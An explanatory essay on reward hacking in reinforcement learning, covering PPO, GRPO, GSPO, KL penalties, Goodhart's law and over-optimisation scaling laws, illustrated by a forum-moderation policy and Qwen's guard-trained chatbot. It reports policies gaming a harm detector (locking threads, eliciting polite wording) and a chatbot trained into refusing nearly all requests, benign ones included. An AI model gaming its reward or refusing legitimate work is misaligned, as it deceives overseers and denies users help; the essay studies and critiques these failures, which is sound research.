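Even the 20 percent limit is only a rough guide to how far a policy can move. In the forum example, the clipped objective is highest when the probability of doing nothing has fallen from 0.70 to 0.56 or below, which frees at least 0.14 for the other three actions. Raising each of those by 20 percent uses only 0.06, so at least one must go over its limit to take up the remaining 0.08, and the objective doesn't determine which. If all of the 0.08 went to locking, the probability of a lock would jump from 0.01 to 0.092 in one update.

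*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all of its benchmark tasks, despite a nominal upper limit of 1.2. One reason is that the clip removes the push from a single recorded decision, but updates based on other decisions change the same network and can move the clipped decision's ratio further. Momentum, a common training technique that keeps part of the previous update's direction, can do this too. Because decisions share a network, a moderation policy that learns to lock quarrels about traffic could also become more likely to lock quarrels about dogs, though nobody seems to have tested this.

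The clip can also let through large changes in the probability of a common action. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of about 0.81, just inside the usual limits. In moderation, a policy could go from intervening in one thread in a hundred to one in five. They mainly criticise the clip's use in language models, which choose among a huge number of possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and allow that it may be good enough where there are few actions. A moderation policy has few actions, but the ratio for a very common action is calculated the same way however many there are.

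A small change to a network's weights can produce a large change in its behaviour. Anand and Getzen (2024), in *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?*, used PPO to train GPT-2, an early language model, on the score of a fixed sentiment classifier. On prompts kept out of training, the average sentiment score rose from 0.27 to 0.80. Almost all of the weights that changed were nearly identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction). This was a small study of a text generator, and a higher classifier score doesn't establish that readers would find the text more positive.

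### Finding an error without looking for it

PPO learns from the actions the policy samples, so a detector error has no effect on training if no sampled action triggers it. Suppose the reference policy locked one thread in 10,000 instead of one in 100. A batch of 256 would then contain a lock only about 2.5 percent of the time, and the first lock would appear after around 40 batches on average. If the probability were exactly zero, the policy would never sample a lock.

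Developers generally want policies to explore, since a policy may try good interventions as rarely as bad ones early in training. Schulman and colleagues include an optional entropy bonus, a term in the objective that grows as the policy spreads its probability over more actions. The bonus raises the chance that a policy will discover a well-timed warning, and equally the chance that it will discover a way to lower the harm score without lowering harm, because the bonus depends only on how spread out the probabilities are.

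Exploration tends to shrink during training. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, describes a feedback loop in which likely choices get reinforced, the policy tries fewer alternatives, and the likely choices become even likelier. This could make a moderation policy slow to recover. If the probability of a warning had fallen to 0.001 by the time an operator added a penalty for locking, and it then grew by 20 percent per update, it would take 35 updates to exceed one half.

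This process doesn't require an intent to deceive. The update uses only the recorded state, the action, its probability and its advantage, so it treats a fooled detector the same as a calmer thread. A policy that picks from four actions can learn to lock threads because locking was followed by high rewards, without representing the detector or the possibility that the detector is wrong.

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that several trained text-generation policies, one of them using PPO, earned high scores from a weak hate-speech classifier without having the effect the score was supposed to measure.

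### GRPO and GSPO

Many newer systems drop the learned value estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), partly because $V$ is typically another model about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computation. GRPO has the policy produce a group of outputs for the same starting point and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

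$R_i$ is the reward for output $i$, $G$ is the group size, and std is the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues count GRPO as a variant of PPO because it keeps the clipped objective.

Without $V$, no learned prediction carries old detector errors from one round to the next, but each new error still enters the advantage through $R_i$. In the basic version of GRPO, one score at the end of an output sets the advantage for every step in it. If a moderation episode got one harm score at the end, a useless first warning would get as much credit as a later lock that reduced the harm.

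Dividing by the standard deviation is one rescaling that amplifies small differences in score. If the policy does nothing in seven of a group of eight attempts at the forum thread and locks it in the other, the lock's advantage is about 2.65. A warning in place of the lock would also have an advantage of about 2.65, although the warning lowered the harm score by 0.15 and the lock lowered it by 0.48. A difference of 0.006 would give the same advantage.

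If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the policy then learns nothing from the group's rewards. Exploration therefore matters here too. In the forum example, a group of eight outputs from the reference policy contains a lock about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

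GRPO compares a group of attempts from the same starting point, such as 64 answers to one question. This is also awkward for moderation on a live platform, because a moderator can't lock a real thread, then rewind it and try a warning instead. GRPO in its usual form would need simulated users, like those used to train the chatbot monitor TrajSafe, and the policy could then exploit errors in the simulation as well as in the detector.

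GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) changes the clip. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that if the reward applies to a whole response, the probability ratio should too. GRPO computes a ratio for every token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, adjusted for its length $|y|$:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

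GSPO computes advantages from the group, using the same kind of reward as GRPO. For a moderation policy that outputs a single token such as "warn", $|y| = 1$ and GSPO's ratio equals GRPO's. The two differ only when the policy writes something longer, such as the text of a warning.

In experiments on mathematics and programming, GSPO clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned more efficiently. Heavy clipping therefore doesn't necessarily make training slow or cautious, and a high clipping rate isn't good evidence that a moderation policy is avoiding the detector's errors. Zheng and colleagues were trying to make training stable and efficient, but when the reward is faulty, a stable algorithm may just reach the highest-scoring action more easily.

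*DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10 percent of older data, because a reward model can fall behind the policy it trains. A moderation team could do the same with its detector, but it would need a separate source of labels for the new conversations, since a detector retrained on its own scores would learn the same errors again.

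## How far a harm score can be optimised before real results get worse

In the forum example, the policy's true value rose for six updates and later fell, while its proxy reward kept climbing. Researchers call this later stage over-optimisation. Nobody seems to have measured when it begins for a moderation policy. The best evidence comes from language models trained on a learned model of people's preferences.

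### A machine in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead. Its output, the gold score, stood in for the true objective. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

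They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, which in most runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The chatbot writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To compare runs, they measured how far each policy had moved from the reference policy by the KL divergence:

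$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies assign the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. In the forum example, the reference policy locks one thread in a hundred, so a policy that always locks has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

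Let d be the square root of the divergence. Under PPO, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where a and b are fitted constants. By calculus, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. That is 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. The formula can't hold at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. For best-of-n the fit was $R(d) = d(a - bd)$, which returns to zero at twice the distance of the peak.

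Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. The best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, also predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in real results with methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula for PPO fitted well, but so did a plain quadratic in d, which is a reason not to rely on the curve's exact shape. When the limits on divergence were loose, most runs did best within the first quarter of the data and then got worse.

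The problem has persisted in recent work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined.

### Larger detectors, more labels, larger policies

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a larger proxy reward model had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats. A better detector therefore allows more training before results decline and gives a better result at the peak.

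More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one pass, but four times as much data raised it substantially. If this holds for harm detectors, a moderation team gains more from new labels than from longer training on old ones.

The size of the policy barely changed how far it could be optimised before its gold score fell. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. These were the only two sizes tested. Rafailov and colleagues saw more over-optimisation in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 6.9 billion. This difference may arise because the policy in their methods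 effectively contains its own reward model, so a larger policy also has a larger reward model.

### What ten times more data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They consider a proxy trained on M comparisons and a policy whose KL divergence from the reference may not exceed K, its divergence budget. Under their assumptions, the expected gain in gold score is at most

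$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

σ is the spread of gold scores among possible responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K keeps the policy from choosing rare, excellent responses often enough, while it cannot identify those responses if M is small. The lower of these two limits caps the gain. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget close to log(pM), since a larger one adds a risk of over-optimisation without raising the maximum gain.

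Extra data has a surprisingly small effect because of the logarithm and the square root. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 3.21 to 3.55, about 11 percent.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-logarithm formula explained roughly 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold score in every setting, including runs with noisy labels, where about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. A plain logarithm did nearly as well for the smallest proxy (without noise, 99.0 percent against 99.2), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for this exact formula.

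In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and policy tilting, which gives more weight to responses with high proxy scores in a fixed pool. Neither method trains a policy, and both can only choose among responses that the reference policy already produces. PPO builds each update on the last, so it can reach behaviour that would almost never appear in such a pool. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

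The theory also assumes that the proxy's mistakes come from comparisons that are too few or too noisy. It doesn't cover mistakes that the annotators share, and collecting more labels from the same annotators won't remove those.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy of four ways this can happen.

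**Regressional.** The proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise. Suppose a moderation team tries many wordings for its warning, on a few threads each. The wordings' real effects have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the noise in each measurement has one of 0.04. If both are normally distributed and independent, the share of an apparent advantage that is real is

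$$\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.36.$$

A wording that seems to beat the average by 0.10 will probably beat it by only 0.036, but the best-scoring wording is still the one most likely to be best. With noise of this kind alone, the true value never falls as the proxy rises, so this noise can't explain the downward half of the hump.

In **extremal** Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Polite wording usually accompanies goodwill, so a detector may learn to treat politeness as a sign of safety. A policy that gets every user to word every sentence politely produces threads unlike any in the detector's training data. Gao and colleagues think this form causes most of the decline they observed, and they read the fall in b for larger proxies as a sign that those proxies score unfamiliar responses more accurately.

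A **causal** failure occurs when the proxy depends on something that accompanies the desired result without producing it. For example, people in calm threads thank each other. If the detector has learned this pattern, a policy can lower the harm score by prompting users to add "thanks" to their replies, even though this does not ease any quarrel between them. This doesn't require extreme behaviour, because even one extra "thanks" makes the score misleading.

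In the **adversarial** case, someone with their own aims manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could. On a platform, users can do it however capable the policy is. For example, a user who wants to keep abusing a neighbour may learn which spellings get past the detector. Chatbot experiments with fixed prompts don't include such users.

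### Why so few proxies are safe to maximise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if an increase in its expected value never comes with a decrease in expected true reward. They prove that, across all policies that assign probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

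Optimising a proxy reward can make real results worse even when the proxy ranks the individual actions correctly. In the forum example, doing nothing, suggesting milder wording and warning have true values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.68. An improved detector might give them proxy rewards of 0.50, 0.66 and 0.68, which is the right order. A policy that does nothing half the time and warns the other half scores 0.59 on both measures. If the policy instead suggests milder wording every time, its proxy reward rises to 0.66 but its true value falls to 0.55.

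This detector is hackable, but training that reached the maximum reward would put a warning in every thread, which is the best available result. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, and they think their own definition may be too strict. They also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of differing policies. If the operator allowed only three fixed rules, each taking the same action every time, the improved detector would rank them correctly, so switching rules could not raise its reward while lowering the true value.

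*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and the expected value of any given reward rises steadily in one direction across the space. For one decision with four actions, the space is a tetrahedron with an action at each corner. Training can move in a direction that improves both the true reward and the proxy until it reaches a face of the tetrahedron, then turn along that face in a direction that improves only the proxy. The forum run made a similar turn when training began to replace warnings.

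### A price on leaving the reference policy

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for divergence from the reference policy. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where R is the proxy reward and β sets the price of each nat. For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{R(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

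Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one because substituting the formula into the objective gives $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. Only the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

So the penalty multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A large β keeps these factors close together and the policy close to the reference. As β shrinks, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring action. The table applies the formula to the forum thread.

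| β | Do nothing | Warn | Milder wording | Lock | Divergence (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.35 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 3.89 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

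The best setting of β is close to 0.2, where the true value improves by less than 0.02. A divergence budget limits how far a policy moves, but the proxy reward still determines the direction. The policy for β = 0.1 has a divergence of 1.35 nats and a true value of 0.53, while a policy that always warns would have a similar divergence, 1.27 nats, and a true value of 0.68.

### Testing the penalty

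Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO and plotted gold score against divergence. The curves for different penalties coincided, so the gold score depended only on the policy's divergence. A penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, which affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

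*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Scores from a stronger judge that was not used in training showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. Raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the rate at which another language model preferred the policy's responses to those of its starting point. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, because early stopping would have the same effect. A heavily penalised policy has moved less far from its starting point by the end of the run, so it may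 be nearer its peak gold score. To contradict Gao and colleagues, an experiment would have to show that a larger penalty gives a higher gold score at the same divergence.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaced the KL penalty with a reward for varied output, makes a stronger case for keeping some tie to the reference policy. A model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at divergences that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters had reached without immediate collapse. Tightening PPO's clip to as little as 0.0001, against the usual 0.2, didn't prevent the over-optimisation. A divergence that was safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another, even in the same family.

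In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue for replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers training towards regions where the reward is flatter. They suspect that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. Their method worked better than a KL penalty across several language-model tasks. However, their theory doesn't cover flat regions where the reward is wrong. A locked thread's harm score stays near zero however the quarrel began, so locking threads could well be such a case, with no sharp peak for training to avoid.

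They also report good results from resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In the forum example, this would undo the penalty. If each stage trains to its optimum with β = 0.2, one reset produces the policy in the table for β = 0.1, and three resets produce the one for 0.05. Resets let the policy keep raising its proxy score, whether that makes real results better or worse.

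Penalties and early stopping are also not always interchangeable. After six updates, the simplified PPO run described earlier had a divergence of about 0.78 nats and a true value of 0.65. A penalised policy at the same divergence has a true value of about 0.55. The PPO run had raised the probabilities of the three better-scoring actions by equal proportions, so most of the increase went to warnings, by far the most common of the three. The penalty's formula gives the largest boost to the highest-scoring action, locking. Real PPO is messier than that run, so the example shows only that the two remedies can differ. Early stopping also requires a measure other than the proxy reward to show when the true value has peaked, since the proxy reward was still rising.

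### A penalty on where conversations end up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the idea that a designer might choose a proxy because it tends to rise and fall with the true reward under ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy.

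The forum example fits this account. Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy reward and true value is about 0.65, which would look respectable in a validation report. Yet a policy trained to the end locks every thread, lowering the true value from 0.55 to 0.38. A policy that always suggested milder wording wouldn't meet the definition of reward hacking, even though it would fool the detector in every thread, because its true value of 0.55 is slightly above the reference policy's 0.5497.

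Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which for a single decision is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

This quantity weighs more heavily against actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Their penalty is the square root of this quantity times $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The penalty gets stronger as the correlation r gets weaker. In the forum example, the resulting policy warns in 78 percent of threads, suggests milder wording in 10 percent and locks 12 percent. Its true value is 0.63, against 0.57 for the best KL penalty. However, r depends on the true reward, so an operator would have to estimate it from carefully judged examples of the reference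 policy's behaviour.

The other change is that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy ends up in each state and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions at each step, and in a long conversation small differences can add up. Suppose a moderation policy intervenes after 5 percent of messages, and training lowers this to 3 percent. The divergence is about 0.005 nats per message, but the share of 20-message threads with no intervention rises from 36 to 54 percent.

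Both changes were tested with PPO in simulations and on a chatbot. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the rows use different scales.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
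| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In every task, training without a penalty left the policy worse than when it started. The KL penalty prevented this but brought no clear improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. In the insulin simulation, a policy could look close to the reference at each dose and still leave patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot response counts as a single step, so the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent for the chatbot and only the choice of divergence differs. The difference in the chatbot results is small compared with the variation between runs.

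These results are evidence against using the standard KL penalty in tasks with many steps, such as moderating a long thread. They don't show whether a penalty works better than early stopping, because the unpenalised policies had already hacked their rewards and weren't stopped at their peaks. Picking the best penalty strength also required the true reward, which an operator doesn't have.

### From preference scores to harm scores

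Most of these curves come from reward models whose scores have no upper limit. A harm score offers some protection because it lies between 0 and 1. With rewards in that range and a KL penalty of weight β, optimisation can change the odds between two actions by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 when β is 0.2, whereas there is no such limit when rewards are unbounded.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. This can happen when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. It can't happen with a score between 0 and 1, because the errors are bounded. An operator would lose that protection by rewarding the raw values from which a guard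 model computes its score, since those have no fixed limits. Bounded errors can still make real results worse. Nothing in the forum example exceeds 1, yet weakening the penalty from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered the true value from 0.57 to 0.42.

The shape of the score may also help. Fu and colleagues recommend rewards that are bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. They subtract the score of a reference response from the reward model's score and pass the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, after adjusting for length, responses from ordinary PPO beat those of the starting model 0.1 percent of the time, while responses from PPO with the reshaped reward beat them 70.8 percent of the time.

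For a guard model that compares its values for "safe" and "unsafe", the reward 1 − h is already a sigmoid. Once h has fallen to 0.02, further training can raise the reward by at most 0.02. But Fu and colleagues got better results when the steep part of the curve lined up with the policy's starting point, whereas a harm score is steepest at 0.5 regardless of where the forum's conversations score. Limiting the reward isn't enough by itself either. When rewards were clipped to a band around their running average, the win rate ended at zero.

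The scaling laws are harder to apply here than the general lesson that a proxy can be pushed too far. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a loss that grows without limit, but a policy with four actions can't lose more than the gap between the reference policy and the worst action. Their distances don't transfer either, because a chatbot can produce a huge variety of responses, while the forum policy reaches its worst possible behaviour after 4.6 nats. There is also no obvious way to convert a harm detector's training set, which usually consists of single labelled texts, into a number of comparisons M.

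A larger difference is what the gold score measures. In the chatbot experiments, the proxy and the gold score were meant to measure the same thing, so a better proxy delayed the decline. A harm score does not count lost speech, so more labels and larger detectors could stop the forum policy from favouring milder wording, but it would still lock every thread.

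## Over-blocking, and rewards that charge for it

Over-blocking means stopping or refusing legitimate activity to keep the harm score low, as when a forum policy locks every thread. Researchers have measured it in a trained chatbot rather than a moderator.

### A chatbot that refused almost everything

Qwen used its detector, Qwen3Guard, as the reward for training Qwen3-4B, a chatbot with 4 billion parameters. The algorithm was GSPO. The chatbot can write out its reasoning before it answers ("thinking" mode) or answer directly, and the guard-only reward covered both parts:

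$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the detector labels the reasoning and the answer safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The label "controversial" counted as not safe. A refusal is about the safest thing a chatbot can write, so it almost always earns a reward of 1, and a useful answer can at best match that.

Qwen expected this problem and also tried a hybrid reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\ u) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\ u) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

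Here u is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. Taking the minimum means an unsafe response gets −10 or less and a refusal gets −5 or less, however high u is. If Qwen had added the penalties to u instead, a high u could have offset the penalty for a very helpful answer to a dangerous question.

The table shows results without thinking, in percent. WildGuard, which supplied none of the training reward, judged safety and refusals.

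| Measure | Before training | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| Responses that refuse | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 |
| Wins on everyday requests (Arena-Hard) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Mathematics problems solved (AIME) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Science questions answered (GPQA) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |

Training with the guard-only reward produced a chatbot that got a perfect safety score but refused nearly every request in the test. With the hybrid reward, the chatbot refused less often than before training, and WildGuard still rated its answers safe almost every time, though a second outside judge gave them lower ratings. The pattern was the same in thinking mode, where the chatbot refused 6.5 percent of requests before training, 95.2 percent after training with the guard-only reward, and 6.2 percent after training with the hybrid reward.

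Some of those refusals were correct. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones, and Qwen doesn't report refusals separately for the two groups. If the 96.6 percent covers all 2,210 prompts, the chatbot must have refused at least about 135 of the benign ones, or 64 percent.

This is partly because the training prompts were all harmful requests, so refusing was never a mistake in the guard-only run. The chatbot still solved mathematics problems as well as before, so the habit of refusing was mostly limited to requests that resembled the training prompts. An operator who checked only the standard benchmarks would have missed the over-refusal.

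The hybrid reward had no term for knowledge or for remembering earlier instructions, and the chatbot got worse at both. Guo and colleagues tested the version that Qwen released after hybrid training. It scored 63.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 72.1 for the original. It averaged 35.9 percent on a test of following instructions over several turns, against 46.5. Scores on Qwen's own benchmarks changed by less than 5 points, so the size of the loss depends on the test.

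### From refusals to locked threads

Refusing, for a chatbot, is roughly equivalent to locking for the forum policy. Both leave the detector with nothing to flag, so a reward based only on the detector's output favours them. The Qwen result gives some reason to expect that a moderation policy with such a reward would over-block, but the two settings differ in important ways.

A chatbot can write an answer that is both safe and helpful, and the hybrid reward steered it towards such answers. But the forum policy can only choose from a set list of actions, so a penalty for locking pushes it towards whichever other action scores best.

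Refusals are also easy to count, because a classifier can recognise them in text. On one benchmark, the version of Qwen3Guard that supplied the reward caught 98.4 percent of refusals, although about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a refusal. Locked threads are just as easy to count, but it is harder to measure the speech that a lock prevents. Locking a thread that contains only insults does little harm, while locking one in which forty residents were about to comment on a street plan does a lot, and the log records the same action in both cases.

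Most forum threads are harmless, unlike Qwen's training prompts. If a thread about cake recipes has a harm score h of 0.03 and locking would lower it to 0.02, the reward 1 − h favours locking by 0.01. A yes-or-no reward like Qwen's would not favour locking that thread, because it already counts as safe. It would instead encourage locking threads near the detector's threshold, which include heated but legitimate arguments. These predictions follow from the two formulas, and nobody seems to have tested them on a moderation policy.

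The size of the penalty for refusing also determines how much risk a policy will take. Suppose that a careful answer has a helpfulness score of 0 when the detector accepts it, and that the detector rejects it with probability q. Answering then earns −10q on average and refusing earns −5, so answering is better whenever q is below 0.5. If refusing earned −1 instead, that limit would fall to 0.1. Choosing these numbers in effect sets a safety policy, and nothing in training checks whether the operator would accept the resulting risk.

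### Charging the forum policy for lost speech

The obvious fix for the forum policy is to subtract the amount of legitimate speech lost, L, from its reward. Suppose for now that the operator can measure L exactly.

| Action | Old reward 1 − h | Lost speech L | New reward 1 − h − L | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warn | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Suggest milder wording | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
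| Lock the thread | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Locking falls from first place to last, which is its correct rank. The policy switches to milder wording rather than warnings, because the detector wrongly counts polite exchanges as peaceful. The true value rises from 0.38 to 0.55, still well below the 0.68 for warnings.

The remaining harm is now harder to see, because the detector scored locked threads correctly but understates the harm in politely worded ones. An operator would probably notice excessive locking quickly because residents complain about it, whereas a forum with polite but harmful threads looks open and civil.

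Raising the penalty for lost speech doesn't make the policy prefer warnings. A weight c above about 0.13 on lost speech makes milder wording score higher than locking, but no weight makes warnings score higher than milder wording, because warnings suppress a little speech and milder wording suppresses none. A flat penalty for every intervention fails too, because it lowers the rewards for warning and for milder wording equally. The policy still suggests milder wording when the flat penalty is below 0.40, and does nothing when it is above 0.40.

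The structure of Qwen's hybrid reward might not help either. If the operator classified a thread as unsafe when h exceeded 0.3, a warning (h = 0.35) would receive the worst penalty and milder wording (h = 0.10) would avoid it. With a threshold of 0.4, both would pass, and the choice between them would depend on the model that scored conversation quality.

Penalizing over-blocking therefore doesn't correct the detector's errors, and it may even lead the policy to exploit them, because over-blocking no longer scores higher.

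The example also assumed an exact measure of L. An operator might instead count posts and penalize the policy when a thread has fewer than usual. A quarrel can produce more posts than a friendly discussion, so the policy could score better by letting quarrels continue.

### Costs as budgets

Predictive Response Optimization, or PRO, is Meta's system for choosing how to respond to suspected scraping, the automated copying of users' information. Wilson and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. They point out that a platform could eliminate abuse by blocking everybody, and they therefore define the task as reducing abuse within fixed limits on cost:

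$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_e \text{Abuse}(e \mid \mathbf{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e \text{Cost}_j(e \mid \mathbf{a}) \le B_j$$

The sums run over all accounts e, **a** is the list of actions taken on them, and $B_j$ is the budget for cost j. One cost might be the number of legitimate posts lost, including posts that users would have written if the platform had not acted on their accounts.

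PRO, a contextual bandit, estimates such losses by comparing the predicted results of different actions. For each kind of action, including no action, it fits a model to accounts that received that action and predicts how much abuse and how much of each kind of loss will follow. For a given account, it then combines each action's predictions into a weighted sum and chooses the action with the best result. Some randomness in the predictions makes PRO occasionally try actions whose effects are uncertain.

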